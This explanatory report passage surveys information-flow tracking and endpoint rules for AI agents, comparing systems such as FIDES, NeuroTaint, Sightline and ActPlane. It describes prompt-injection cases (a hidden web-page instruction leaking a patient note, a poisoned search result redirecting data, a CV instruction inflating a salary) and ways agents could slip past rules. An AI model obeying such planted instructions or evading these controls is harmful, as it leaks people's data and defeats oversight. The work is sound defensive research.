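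A single command is a natural unit for tracing an agent's data. Tether runs each command separately and uses its system calls to work out which data it may have moved. If a command copies the price list, the copy gets only the price list's label, even if the agent read the salaries a minute earlier.

Tether is less precise for text that the model writes. When data enters the model's context, Tether adds the data's label to the whole context, and a file written from that context gets all the labels collected so far. A summary that the model wrote after reading the salaries would have the salary label, whatever it contained. Labels are therefore effectively tracked by session again for the documents that agents most often produce for office workers.

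Sistla and colleagues provide some of the few measurements of how much cautious tracking interferes with normal work. Tether also blocks actions based on labels, so false labels can make it stop harmless work. In recordings of coding agents, it wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless sessions in one benchmark and 5.0% in another. These rates exclude sessions involving things Tether could not trace, such as databases and background services. They also count only false labels that led to a block, so the share of false links could be much higher.

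The finest units are a program's individual instructions. TaintDroid avoided tracking at this level because it slows programs down, by 2 to 10 times or more according to the 2020 survey. In the worked example, instruction-level tracking could remove most of the 140 false links if ordinary programs had done all the work. It could not remove those for the customer summary when the model runs on a provider's servers, because the tracker can't reach the computer that turns salaries into a sentence.

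## Tracing data through the language model

Suppose the spreadsheet in the customer summary example lists three salaries, $54,200, $61,300 and $70,500, and the finished summary gives a labour cost of about $62,000 per person. That is the average of the salaries, but it does not appear in the spreadsheet. File and process labels could show that the agent read the spreadsheet before it wrote the summary, but not whether the model calculated the figure from the salaries or found it in the contract.

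### Why the trace breaks at the model

If an ordinary program had calculated the average, an investigator could read its code to find out which cells it used. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sightline* that a language model instead transforms its input through its weights, the numbers set during training, and no line of code describes what happens to a particular value.

The model handles text as tokens and writes one token at a time. For each new token, a mechanism called attention determines how much information the model takes from each earlier token. It usually takes at least a little from all of them, so *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer et al., 2026) starts from the assumption that any token in the context may influence any token in the output.

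The amount of attention a passage receives doesn't show whether it affected the output either. Xu and colleagues proved that part of a model can give a passage almost all of its attention without the passage changing the result, and that a passage with almost no attention can still determine the output.

Tracing also requires a definition of what counts as using an input. Xu and colleagues count an input as reaching the output if the output copies or transforms the input's content, or if that content determines a decision, a selection, a calculated value or the format. By this definition, all three salaries reached the summary through the average.

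### Copying, rewriting, influence and memory

The simplest flow is copying, as when the summary quotes the salary of $61,300.

A model can also paraphrase what it read. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a research agent that reads a web page with a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in its memo, in "polished analyst language". The memo reports the patient's cancer and treatment without quoting the note.

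Data can influence an agent's decision even if the agent copies none of it. In another example from Cai and colleagues, an agent runs a particular tool only if an email contains the word "urgent". The tool call need not include anything from the email. Their longer test case is a less clear example. A poisoned search result tells an agent to submit its findings to a certain web address, and the agent does so. They write that such attacks leave no trace in the data sent, but the agent copies the address in the tool call from the search result, so a text search could find it.

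Finally, an agent can store data in its memory and use it in a later session. In a test case with the memory software Mem0, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million. Three days later, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it. The agent copies or rewrites the forecast as it would any other text, but the second session's log starts with the retrieved note and doesn't show where it came from.

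### Searching for the same text

A text fingerprint is a short code calculated from a passage. Monitoring software can store fingerprints of confidential passages and look for the same codes in outgoing text. This is fast and works well for long quotations.

Fingerprint matching works poorly for salaries. A fingerprint of "$61,300" does not match "sixty-one thousand three hundred dollars", the rounded figure "$61,000" or the average salary of $62,000. Software could convert written numbers to digits and accept approximate matches, but then it would also match an item on the price list that costs $61,000. Even an exact match is weak evidence, because such a short number could have come from somewhere else.

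NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' tracing system, uses two methods of this kind. One adds a unique marker, called a canary, to the text a tool returns. If the marker appears in a later tool call, some of that text was almost certainly copied. But the model may copy the salary without the marker, and NeuroTaint cannot add a marker to a source it cannot modify.

The other method finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, possibly with gaps, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. NeuroTaint normally reports a match at 0.15 or above, a low threshold that Cai and colleagues chose because the text in a tool call is often short. This catches partial quotations, but the $62,000 average would still share almost no text with the spreadsheet.

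### Comparing meanings

An embedding represents the meaning of a passage as a list of numbers. A small language model produces the list, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two passages, their cosine similarity is

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the passages are unrelated. NeuroTaint reports a match at 0.60, or at 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.

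One relevant sentence in a long document has little effect on the document's embedding, so NeuroTaint also splits the source into groups of a few sentences and compares each group with the tool call.

This method would probably connect "a senior engineer earns a little over sixty thousand" with that engineer's row in the spreadsheet. It might also connect the $62,000 average with the salaries, since both are about pay. But a sentence from a public website about the industry's average pay could match the salaries just as well. Comparing embeddings shows that two passages are about similar things, but not that one came from the other.

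### FIDES and conservative labelling

Tether gives a model's output every label in the context, regardless of which parts of it the model used. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) applies the same rule in FIDES, a Microsoft agent system that checks labels before each tool call.

A FIDES label can specify who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece was. Suppose the analyst (A) and the customer (C) may read the price list and the contract, while the analyst and a human resources manager (H) may read the spreadsheet. Once all three are in the context, the permitted readers of the model's output are

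{A, C} ∩ {A, C} ∩ {A, H} = {A}.

FIDES would block the summary from the shared workspace because the customer would see it there. It would do so whether the summary quoted, reworded, rounded or averaged a salary, or contained only prices.

The contract is also untrusted, because the customer wrote it. FIDES can require that nothing untrusted influenced a consequential action such as posting a document. This rule would help against a hidden instruction in the contract, but it would also block the post if the contract were harmless.

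Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling "may be overly conservative". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the spread of labels through language models an open problem and says the combined label is the only safe assumption for now.

The assumption is usually correct for a single request to a model. Xu and colleagues examined prompts from 2,103 groups of open-source projects and found that 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output. Programmers had inserted these inputs for the model to use, so the share that does not reach the output is probably higher when an agent reads a whole folder.

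A tracker is wrong more often when it follows data further. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examined 353 pairs of a model input and a sensitive operation later in the same program. The input reached the operation in 110 of them, so a tracker that assumed it always did would have been wrong for 69% of the pairs.

### Keeping data out of the context

FIDES reduces over-labelling by keeping some data away from the main model. If a tool result has a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES can store the result in a variable and give the model only the variable's name. The model can still tell a tool to send the variable's contents to someone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this approach to the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

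Some tasks require a model to read the hidden data. FIDES can pass the data to a second, isolated model with no tools and store the answer in another variable. For the customer summary, the main model could use the isolated one to summarise only the price list and the contract, so the salary label would not spread to the result. This works only if the files arrive separately, because if the script returns the text of all three as one block, they get one combined label.

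The main model may also need part of an answer to decide what to do next. FIDES can limit that answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list, and record the limit in the label. A rule could then allow a yes-or-no answer based on an untrusted email, because a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

The same exception is riskier for confidential numbers. Seventeen well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify any whole-dollar salary up to $131,072, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. Under Costa and colleagues' definition, combining two yes-or-no answers produces another yes-or-no label, so the labels would not record how much the answers revealed together.

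Researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without its rules, and none against FIDES with them. The researchers had labelled a type of field as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own files wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use, so it shouldn't expect the same result.

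The rules also stopped legitimate work. On office tasks without attacks, they cut the basic agent's completion rate from 75% to 37%, while FIDES completed 59% with them. On chat tasks, the basic agent fell from 93.3% to 20.0%, while FIDES completed 47.6%. On travel tasks with the rules, FIDES completed 41% and the basic agent 73%. Costa and colleagues attribute this gap to GPT-4o's trouble with variables, and FIDES reached 68% with OpenAI's o1. Both models are old, and a current one might do better.

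This evaluation is less informative about salaries than about prompt injection, because FIDES hid data in variables only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential. Costa and colleagues also don't try to prevent implicit flows, in which an outsider learns something from the agent's choice of actions.

### Removing a source and trying again

A counterfactual test estimates what the model would have done without a source. For the customer summary, an investigator could take the saved context, replace the spreadsheet's text with neutral text, and run the model again. If the new summary no longer gives a labour cost of $62,000, the spreadsheet probably influenced the original one. The test doesn't depend on matching words or digits, so it can detect a reworded, rounded or averaged salary. It can also show that a source changed which tool the agent used.

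The result depends on how much the investigator removes. Without the $61,300 salary, the average of the other two is $62,350, which still rounds to $62,000. A test that removed only that salary would show no change in the rounded average, even though the model had used the salary in the calculation.

Copies are a more common problem. If the agent read both the spreadsheet and the script's temporary copy, the model could take the salaries from the copy after the investigator had removed the spreadsheet. Xu and colleagues added two further copies of a value to a prompt and tested whether removal could distinguish the original from an unrelated passage. Removing a single copy ranked the two correctly in 54.0–68.8% of comparisons, depending on the model, down from 92.9–96.6% without the extra copies. Guessing would be correct half the time. Removing every copy at once would avoid the problem,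 and file lineage could help an investigator find the copies.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed summary may be due to chance. An investigator may need to run each version several times.

Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that uses such tests for labelling. The method estimates which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again using only those messages. If those messages don't include the spreadsheet, the new summary doesn't need the salary label, because the model wrote it without access to the salaries.

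### Measuring influence inside the model

GIF, a method from Štorek and colleagues, measures how strongly a passage influences the output, not only whether it does. It estimates how much small changes to the model's internal representation of the passage would shift the probabilities of the next token. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

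In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the agent to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF estimates that 82 bits flow from the hidden instruction to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the text. A rule could stop the recommendation because untrusted text influenced it more than the criteria did.

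This approach has difficulty when the model is nearly certain of its next token, because small changes then hardly affect the probabilities. Xu and colleagues tested GIF on the fifth of outputs where each model was most confident. The original GIF ranked an input that reached the output above one that did not in 49.2–65.0% of comparisons, and a version they adapted for longer outputs did so in 62.5–75.3%. Štorek and colleagues report that GIF found nearly all the harmful flows in their own tests of prompt injection and privacy leaks. The two teams measured different things, and Xu and colleagues were also promoting a competing tool.

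That tool, Sightline, runs a recorded prompt and response through a model once and measures how much attention the response gave to each input. It was trained on labelled examples to recognise the attention patterns that indicate an input was used. Users can set the share of real flows it may miss. With this set to about 1%, Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary labels that conservative labelling would have added, depending on the model.

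The reference answers may contain errors because they came from three language models' judgements about which inputs reached each output. Xu and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on these judgements, using cases where a unique value from the input appeared word for word in the output. Sightline detected all 476 of these copies.

Sightline can analyse a different model from the one that wrote the response. An open model can analyse a commercial model's recorded text about as accurately as its own, so an organisation would not need access to the provider's servers. The organisation would still need the complete prompt and a computer that can run the open model. In the tests, each request took 0.12–0.20 seconds on a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory, far more memory than most laptops have.

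### The salary figure under each method

None of these studies tested a salary in a customer summary, so the table shows each method's expected result for the $61,300 salary and for the average of all three.

| Method | "Sixty-one thousand three hundred dollars" | "About $61,000" | "An average of $62,000" | Only prices in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text fingerprint | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Correctly finds nothing |
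| Embedding | Probably finds it | Probably finds it | May find it | May raise a false alarm if the topics are similar |
| Conservative labelling | Labels the summary | Labels the summary | Labels the summary | Labels the summary unnecessarily |
| Removing the whole spreadsheet | Finds it, unless a copy remains | Finds it, unless a copy remains | Finds it, unless a copy remains | Usually finds nothing |

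### How NeuroTaint combines the methods

Cai and colleagues published NeuroTaint in April 2026. It reconstructs flows from an agent's log after the agent has acted, in three steps:

1. It builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and of the sources that could have reached each one. When the agent saves something in memory, NeuroTaint saves its label too, and restores the label when the agent retrieves the text.
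2. For each sink, meaning an action that could send data out or do harm, it looks for content from those sources. It searches for canaries first, then for shared text and finally for similar meanings.
3. If it finds no match, it gives another language model the original context and a version with the source replaced by neutral text. It asks whether the agent would still have made the same tool call.

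In the last step, as the paper describes the prompt, the second model predicts what the agent would do in a counterfactual test, and the confidence score is that model's own estimate.

Saving labels with stored data can also help a system that enforces rules. *SPA* (2026) saves labels with the data that agents keep between requests. When an agent retrieves a stored item, the system adds its label to the new flow and checks it before the next tool call.

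### The TaintBench comparison

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues created TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, data from an untrusted source was meant to reach or influence a sink. The rest were harmless tasks, many with the same kinds of source and sink. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

The table compares NeuroTaint with FIDES, and adds a detector that flags every scenario.

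| Detector | Real flows found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Flag everything | 200 | 200 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, which for NeuroTaint is 187 out of 203. Recall is the share of real flows that the detector found, or 187 out of 200. F1 combines the two:

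F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if both are high, and it doesn't count harmless scenarios that the detector correctly left alone.

FIDES scored lower than a detector that flags everything, which is surprising for a system designed to label too much. If it worked as Costa and colleagues describe, it should have missed few flows within a single session. It raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. Cai and colleagues say they gave both systems the same lists of sources and sinks, so the reason is unclear.

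They also say that FIDES cannot detect the poisoned search result that redirects an agent to another tool. In the FIDES paper, however, a tool call that the model writes after reading untrusted text is itself untrusted, so FIDES can block it. The version of FIDES in TaintBench therefore seems weaker than the published design. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark by other researchers, the two systems had almost equal F1 scores in the basic setting, 0.993 for FIDES and 0.994 for NeuroTaint. That benchmark tests for unsafe actions, not data flows.

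The comparison is fairer for memory, where NeuroTaint found 28 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents and FIDES found 5. Cai and colleagues explain that FIDES loses its labels when a session ends, whereas NeuroTaint was built to save them.

The two systems also have different purposes. FIDES has to allow or block a tool call before it runs, and a false alarm may be acceptable if the alternative is a leak. NeuroTaint examines the log afterwards. It could show the analyst that the summary contained salary data, but the customer might already have read the summary.

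### How far to trust NeuroTaint's score

Cai and colleagues wrote both the detector and the scenarios. To limit the resulting bias, two of them reviewed all 400 scenarios, and the team settled the correct answers before comparing the systems. But the scenarios cover the same kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find, and real office work may include other kinds.

The paper's similarity thresholds also raise doubts. NeuroTaint normally reports a match in meaning when the similarity score reaches 0.60, but the paper gives a threshold of 0.95 for what it calls safe-control policies. If this means that the harmless scenarios had the stricter threshold, the test settings depended partly on knowing which scenarios were harmless, and NeuroTaint would probably raise more false alarms in practice.

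Of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms, 14 were in scenarios where the agent's output is about the same topic as the source but doesn't come from it. TaintBench includes 14 such scenarios, and NeuroTaint flagged all of them, but it flagged only 2 of the other 186 harmless scenarios. This type of error would matter in the customer summary, because the price list, the contract and the salary spreadsheet are all about costs.

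The precision of 0.921 also depends on real flows making up half the benchmark. If 1 in 100 checks on a laptop involved a real flow, the same error rates would produce about 94 correct alarms and 792 false ones in 10,000 checks, so only about 11% of the alarms would be correct. That share could be much higher if few harmless outputs resembled their sources.

Stronger models make the score harder to interpret. With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model resisted some attacks, so the expected flow never took place. TaintBench still counts those scenarios as flows because its answers are based on what was supposed to happen, so a detector that correctly reported no flow would be marked wrong.

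The audit added little overhead, averaging 0.25 seconds per execution and 457 tokens per counterfactual question. The larger practical limit is that NeuroTaint relies on the agent's log, so it could not trace the file in the earlier upload script example.

### Observed, inferred and declared links

A finished graph can make a guess look as solid as a logged event, so the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, like Zhao, separates observed, inferred and declared links. Its observed links, which it calls instrumented, come from logs, as Zhao's do. An inferred link comes from a later judgement by a person or a model, or from repeating the run with a source removed. A declared link is the agent's own claim about what it used, whereas Zhao uses "declared" for links from extra logging.

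The customer summary could have all three kinds of link. The log would record that the script returned the salaries to the model and that the agent posted the summary, so those links are observed. The link from the salaries to the $62,000 average is inferred. If the agent tells the analyst that it used only the price list and the contract, the links from those two sources to the summary are declared.

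More detailed logging cannot turn the inferred link into an observed one, because even a log of every token would not show what the model would have written without the spreadsheet. The survey advises organisations that need to answer such questions to log each step and spend the rest of their budget on making runs repeatable and having people check the links.

The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which data influenced its output either. The survey treats this reasoning as a declaration of what the model used, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. Data that did influence an action may still not justify it, as when an agent acts on a false note in its memory.

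Declared links are still useful if software can check them. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a system that requires an agent to name the source of every value in a tool call and to say whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Because these answers can be wrong, the system also searches for the value in untrusted text that the agent has read. If the agent reports that a payment address came from the user but the same address appears in an email, that is a reason for suspicion. The search would not help with the average salary, because an agent could report that it had generated the $62,000 figure and no matching text would contradict it.

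*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a graph from an agent's log and keeps different kinds of evidence separate. The software first links steps that refer to the same file, web address or identifier. It stores weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates and marks any changes a language model makes to the graph, so an investigator can check the uncertain links first. Wu and colleagues have labelled 234 correct links by hand in 10 logs but have not yet published an error rate. They say the field lacks benchmarks with known correct links.

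## Rules based on the application, the destination or the context

An organisation may want software on the endpoint to stop some of an agent's actions, as well as record them. That software needs rules, and a rule can separate permitted actions from forbidden ones only by the facts it uses:

- An application rule uses the identity of the program, as in "only approved agents may upload files".
- A destination rule uses the place the data is going, as in "uploads may go only to approved workspaces".
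- A content rule uses what a file or message contains. It may look for a pattern, such as a bank account number, or for a sensitivity label, which is a classification such as "Confidential" that a person or program has attached to a file.
- A context-based rule can use all of these facts and also the data's origin, the person or agent acting, the task and earlier actions.

A sensitivity label describes how confidential a file is, whereas the labels in lineage tracking record which sources may have influenced the file. DLP products often combine several kinds of rule. For example, Cloudflare lets customers use detection patterns and Microsoft's sensitivity labels in the same policy.

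### Three transfers under each kind of rule

Suppose a company has approved the analyst's agent, the customer's workspace and the payroll provider. The agent posts the price list to the workspace, as the analyst wanted, but then also posts salaries there, which nobody wanted. A colleague in human resources uses an unapproved application to send the salaries to the payroll provider, which needs them to pay the staff.

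| Rule | Prices to the customer | Salaries to the customer | Salaries to the payroll provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Destination | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Content | Allows | Blocks, if it recognises the salaries | Blocks, if it recognises the salaries |
| Context-based | Allows | Blocks, if the origin is known | Can allow, or hold for approval |

The application and destination rules both allow the upload that sends salaries to the customer, so requiring an upload to pass both would not stop it. The content rule can stop that upload, but it also blocks the payroll transfer.

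The company could fix this with a rule that combines content and destination, allowing salaries to go only to the payroll provider. If the software recognises the salaries, the rule handles them correctly without any record of earlier actions. It fails when the content doesn't reveal its origin. An average labour cost of $62,000 contains no individual salary, and a price list negotiated with another customer may look just like this customer's. Only a rule that uses the data's origin can separate such cases.

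The payroll transfer has the right recipient, but if the application uses a remote model, the model's provider may receive the salary data too. A context-based rule could therefore hold the transfer until someone has checked the application.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the same data may properly go to one recipient and not to another. Nissenbaum (2004) developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with public surveillance, which older theories of privacy had not explained satisfactorily. She argued that each social setting has its own norms about which information people may gather and pass on. In a medical setting, for example, it is appropriate for patients to discuss their physical condition but not their salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*).

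*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy, and describes each flow by five parameters. The table applies these parameters to the two salary transfers.

| Parameter | Salaries to the customer | Salaries to the payroll provider |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom the data is about) | Employees | Employees |
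| Sender | Their employer | Their employer |
| Recipient | A customer | A payroll provider |
| Type of information | Salaries | Salaries |
| Transmission principle (the condition on the flow) | None that permits it | In confidence, to pay the employees |

Three of the five parameters are identical, so a rule based only on the type of information must treat the transfers alike. Consent is one of many transmission principles; a legal duty to disclose is another. Strictly, the theory covers only personal information, so it doesn't apply to the price list. A company can describe flows of business secrets with the same parameters, but its own policy then replaces social norms.

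Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of existing norms, then evaluates them by weighing the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She acknowledges the objection that a practice may be established only because it suits powerful people, and hopes that this evaluation would expose such cases. The objection applies to endpoint rules because employers usually write them and the data is often about employees.

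Nissenbaum also asks whether the norms for a piece of data are sufficient for new information inferred from it. A company might be willing to tell a customer its average salary but not what any one employee earns. If it had only three employees, however, anyone who knew the average and two of the salaries could calculate the third.

Nissenbaum has become more sympathetic to adding a sixth parameter, the use of the information. A rule about use would be hard to enforce on an endpoint, because software there cannot observe what the payroll provider does with the salaries after receiving them.

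*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the theory to agents that pass data to outside tools, and argues that permission to read information doesn't imply permission to pass it on. A postal address, for example, may be appropriate in a delivery request but not in a question to product support. Such norms can be turned into software rules. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites early work by Barth and colleagues that expressed privacy legislation in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Their framework took the norms as an input, so somebody still had to decide what they were.

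### The case for context-based rules

The argument for enforcing context-based rules on an endpoint has four premises:

1. The same application and destination serve both permitted and forbidden flows.
2. Software can observe the facts that separate them.
3. It can decide before the data leaves.
4. It makes few enough errors for an organisation to let it block actions.

Cyberhaven supports the first premise with the example of an analyst who copies a report to either an approved drive or a personal account. Cyberhaven says older DLP software can't distinguish the two actions. But the destinations differ, so a rule that could tell the accounts apart would be enough. The customer summary is a better example because the agent, the account and the workspace are the same whether it contains prices or salaries.

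A survey of 400 security decision-makers in Britain and the United States, commissioned by the security vendor BlackFog, also suggests that approving applications is not enough. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports that 77% of organisations that had experienced a data incident said it involved an approved AI tool. Employees may use approved tools more, so the figure doesn't show that these tools are riskier.

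One objection is that the company could instead keep the agent from opening data it shouldn't use. If the agent could not open the salary spreadsheet, nobody would need to trace its contents. Andrew Bales, the Gartner analyst, told IT Brew that companies should restrict people and AI to specific environments, which may mean configuring the platform where the data is stored.

Restricting access is simpler and more reliable than tracing when it is practical. But to restrict access, somebody has to know that the spreadsheet is in the folder, and some tasks need both kinds of data. An analyst might use salaries to work out a price, then send the customer only the price. In that case, the company has to control what the agent does with the salaries after reading them.

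### Whether software can observe the difference

An agent's task is harder to observe than its files and connections. A system call doesn't contain the reason for an upload, the spreadsheet may have been created before monitoring began, and the link between the salaries and a sentence in the summary is only inferred.

The study of 64 software projects in the ActPlane paper shows how often rules depend on such missing facts. Zheng and colleagues extracted 2,116 statements from the projects' instructions to coding agents and classified 1,361 of them as policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on an action. The policies needed different kinds of check:

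| What a check would need | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Judgement about reasoning or style | 17% |
| The contents of a file | 38% |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% |
| A history of several events | 16% |

In 81% of the projects, at least one policy needed history. Software could in principle check every policy outside the first row, but 73.6% of those policies left out information it would need. This total is made up of 64.2% that depended on the project and 9.4% that depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change. Of the policies that needed history, 95% also needed project or task information.

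These were instructions to programmers' agents, so the shares could be quite different for office work. But they show that an administrator must know the project or the task to write most such rules in advance.

Software doesn't have to observe a purpose if someone states it beforehand in terms of files, programs and addresses. In ActPlane, the agent can state it. ContractWarden, another Linux system, leaves the decision to a person, and some commercial products infer the purpose from the user's request.

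### How ActPlane's rules work

Zheng and colleagues published ActPlane in June 2026. An ActPlane rule has a source (a program, a file or a network address), a target (an operation such as starting a program or opening a connection), an effect, a reason to give the agent and, optionally, a condition.

One project's instructions include the policy "Data read from .env must not reach the network." Software projects often keep passwords and access keys in a file called `.env`. In ActPlane's language, the rule could look like this:

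```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"
rule keep-keys-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "Keys from .env must stay on this computer."
```

The first line creates a label called `SECRET` for any file named `.env`. The rule then forbids every process with that label from connecting to any address.

A rule can use `block`, `notify` or `kill`. ActPlane refuses the operation before it takes place with `block`, lets it go ahead and sends the agent a message with `notify`, and ends the process after the operation with `kill`. Conditions can also depend on the order of events. For example, a rule might allow an agent to save a finished version of its code only if the tests have succeeded since the last change to a source file.

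ActPlane stores the labels of each process, file and network address as 64 bits, and passes them on when a program starts another program or reads or writes data. At each of these events, it combines the old and new labels with OR, as Agent-Warden does. Because ActPlane uses separate bits rather than Agent-Warden's single mark, it can distinguish salaries from prices.

The kernel checks the rules at each event ActPlane covers, so they also apply to a script the agent wrote earlier and to the programs that script starts. A check on tool calls could miss both. `block` requires the kernel's BPF security module to be active, and ActPlane's code documentation lists a function that checks this.

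### Adding rules without weakening others

ActPlane lets an agent write rules because the agent has already read the project and the request. To stop a mistaken or manipulated agent from removing its own limits, ActPlane groups processes into domains. A domain D has all the rules of the domain above it, plus its own:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D).

The company could load the `.env` rule before the agent starts. The agent could then add a rule that confines a helper agent to one folder, and the helper would have to follow both rules. The kernel rejects any change that removes or weakens an inherited rule. It also stops an agent from creating a label that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule.

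If a prompt injection took over the agent while it was writing its own rules, those rules might be useless, but the inherited `.env` rule would still apply. The protection depends on what the inherited rule covers. An agent could get around a rule against running `git` by using another program that does the same thing. A rule against network connections is harder to avoid, because the kernel can check the connection whichever program makes it.

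### A label that never goes away

The `.env` rule works well until the agent needs the network again. Suppose an agent is fixing a login page and its own process reads `.env` to find the name of a setting.

| Time | Action | Does the agent have the label? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Downloads a public code package | No | Allowed |
| 10:05 | Reads `.env` | Yes, from now on | Allowed |
| 10:06 | Tries to upload the keys to an unknown server | Yes | Blocked correctly |
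| 10:20 | Tries to download another public package | Yes | Blocked unnecessarily |

The download at 10:20 is unrelated to the keys, but ActPlane normally never removes a label. The label also spreads through files the agent writes, so other programs that open them could lose network access too.

The rule can also stop the agent from reaching its own model. An agent with a remote model needs the network for every turn, but after it read `.env`, the rule would block any new connection to the provider. The company could exempt the provider's address, but the agent could then send the keys there as part of its context.

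ActPlane lets a rule author name a program that may remove a label. For instance, a small program could read `.env` and return only the names of the settings. The company would have to trust that program, as HiStar's users trust the program that removes labels from a virus scanner's results. None of the policies that Zheng and colleagues translated into ActPlane rules used this option. They say this is because the tasks were too short for labels to build up.

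Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this build-up "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In a simulator, they varied the number of agents, the connections between them and the tools each one had. The structure of the system was strongly associated with how much useful work the labels prevented, with correlations of up to 0.96 in absolute value. A company could therefore reduce label creep by dividing work among agents that share less data, but Gregory and colleagues conclude that it also needs ways to remove labels.

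Another option is to label smaller pieces of data. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes session-wide labels as safe but unusable, because one excerpt from an untrusted web page marks everything in the agent's memory. Its system instead labels each remembered item according to the sources that support it. The system can misidentify those sources and miss a label, so the kernel also enforces fixed limits on the agent's actions.

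### Limits that a person has authorised

ContractWarden has a much smaller rule language than ActPlane. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, let a person choose one of three settings for each file or folder on a list of protected items:

- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` stops the agent from opening or changing the item.
- `no_egress` lets the agent use the item locally, but any process that has read it loses access to the network.

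A model may suggest the settings, but they take effect only after a person has confirmed every one. ContractWarden then holds the agent's process until the kernel has loaded the rules, so the agent cannot act before they apply. The `no_egress` restriction, which an ordinary task cannot remove, spreads through files and through several direct channels between processes, including the pipes that Agent-Warden doesn't follow.

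For the customer summary, the analyst could choose `allow` for the price list and the contract and `deny` for the salary spreadsheet. The agent could then write and post the summary without opening the salaries. If the analyst wanted the agent to use the salaries locally, they could choose `no_egress` instead, but this would cut the agent off from a remote model as soon as the restriction reached the agent's process.

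ContractWarden cannot express the rule that salaries may go only to the payroll provider, because it has no list of permitted destinations. It also doesn't protect anything the user hasn't listed. An analyst who had forgotten about the spreadsheet would probably not have listed it separately, and might choose `allow` for the whole folder. Cui and colleagues accept that people can choose badly, and have not yet tested how well people choose.

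### Products that infer what the user wants

Bedrock Data's Agent DLP tries to infer the business purpose behind a task without requiring a decision about each file. According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, it judges each action by the inferred purpose, the earlier actions and the organisation's policy. It can alert the security team, mask sensitive data or block the action. Security teams write the policies in ordinary language, and the product can run as a hook in agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

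This could help when an agent does something unrelated to its task, such as uploading a folder because of a hidden instruction. It is less clear how much the purpose would help with the customer summary. The analyst asked for a summary of the whole folder to share with the customer, so reading the spreadsheet and posting the result both fit the request. The product would still need a policy against sharing salary data with customers, and a way to recognise the average as salary data.

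Cyberhaven's chief executive, Nishant Doshi, describes a similar case in Help Net Security's *Cyberhaven launches Agentic Data Security to track and control AI data use*. He says many companies' first data incident with an agent may involve one that did exactly what someone asked, but with data it should not have touched. Cyberhaven's product relies on lineage and extends a company's existing policies for people to agents.

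ContractWarden users can know in advance which files the agent may open, whereas an inferred purpose may be wrong, particularly if the request was short. Inference takes less of the user's time and can cover files that nobody thought to list. Neither company's announcement includes an error rate, so we can't tell how often their products would block the salary data or interrupt harmless work.

### Deciding before the data leaves

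Some monitoring points in Linux let software refuse an operation, while others only report it afterwards. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, a system that checks each rule before loading it and rejects any that would block an event the kernel can only report, so that administrators don't rely on a block that the kernel can't enforce.

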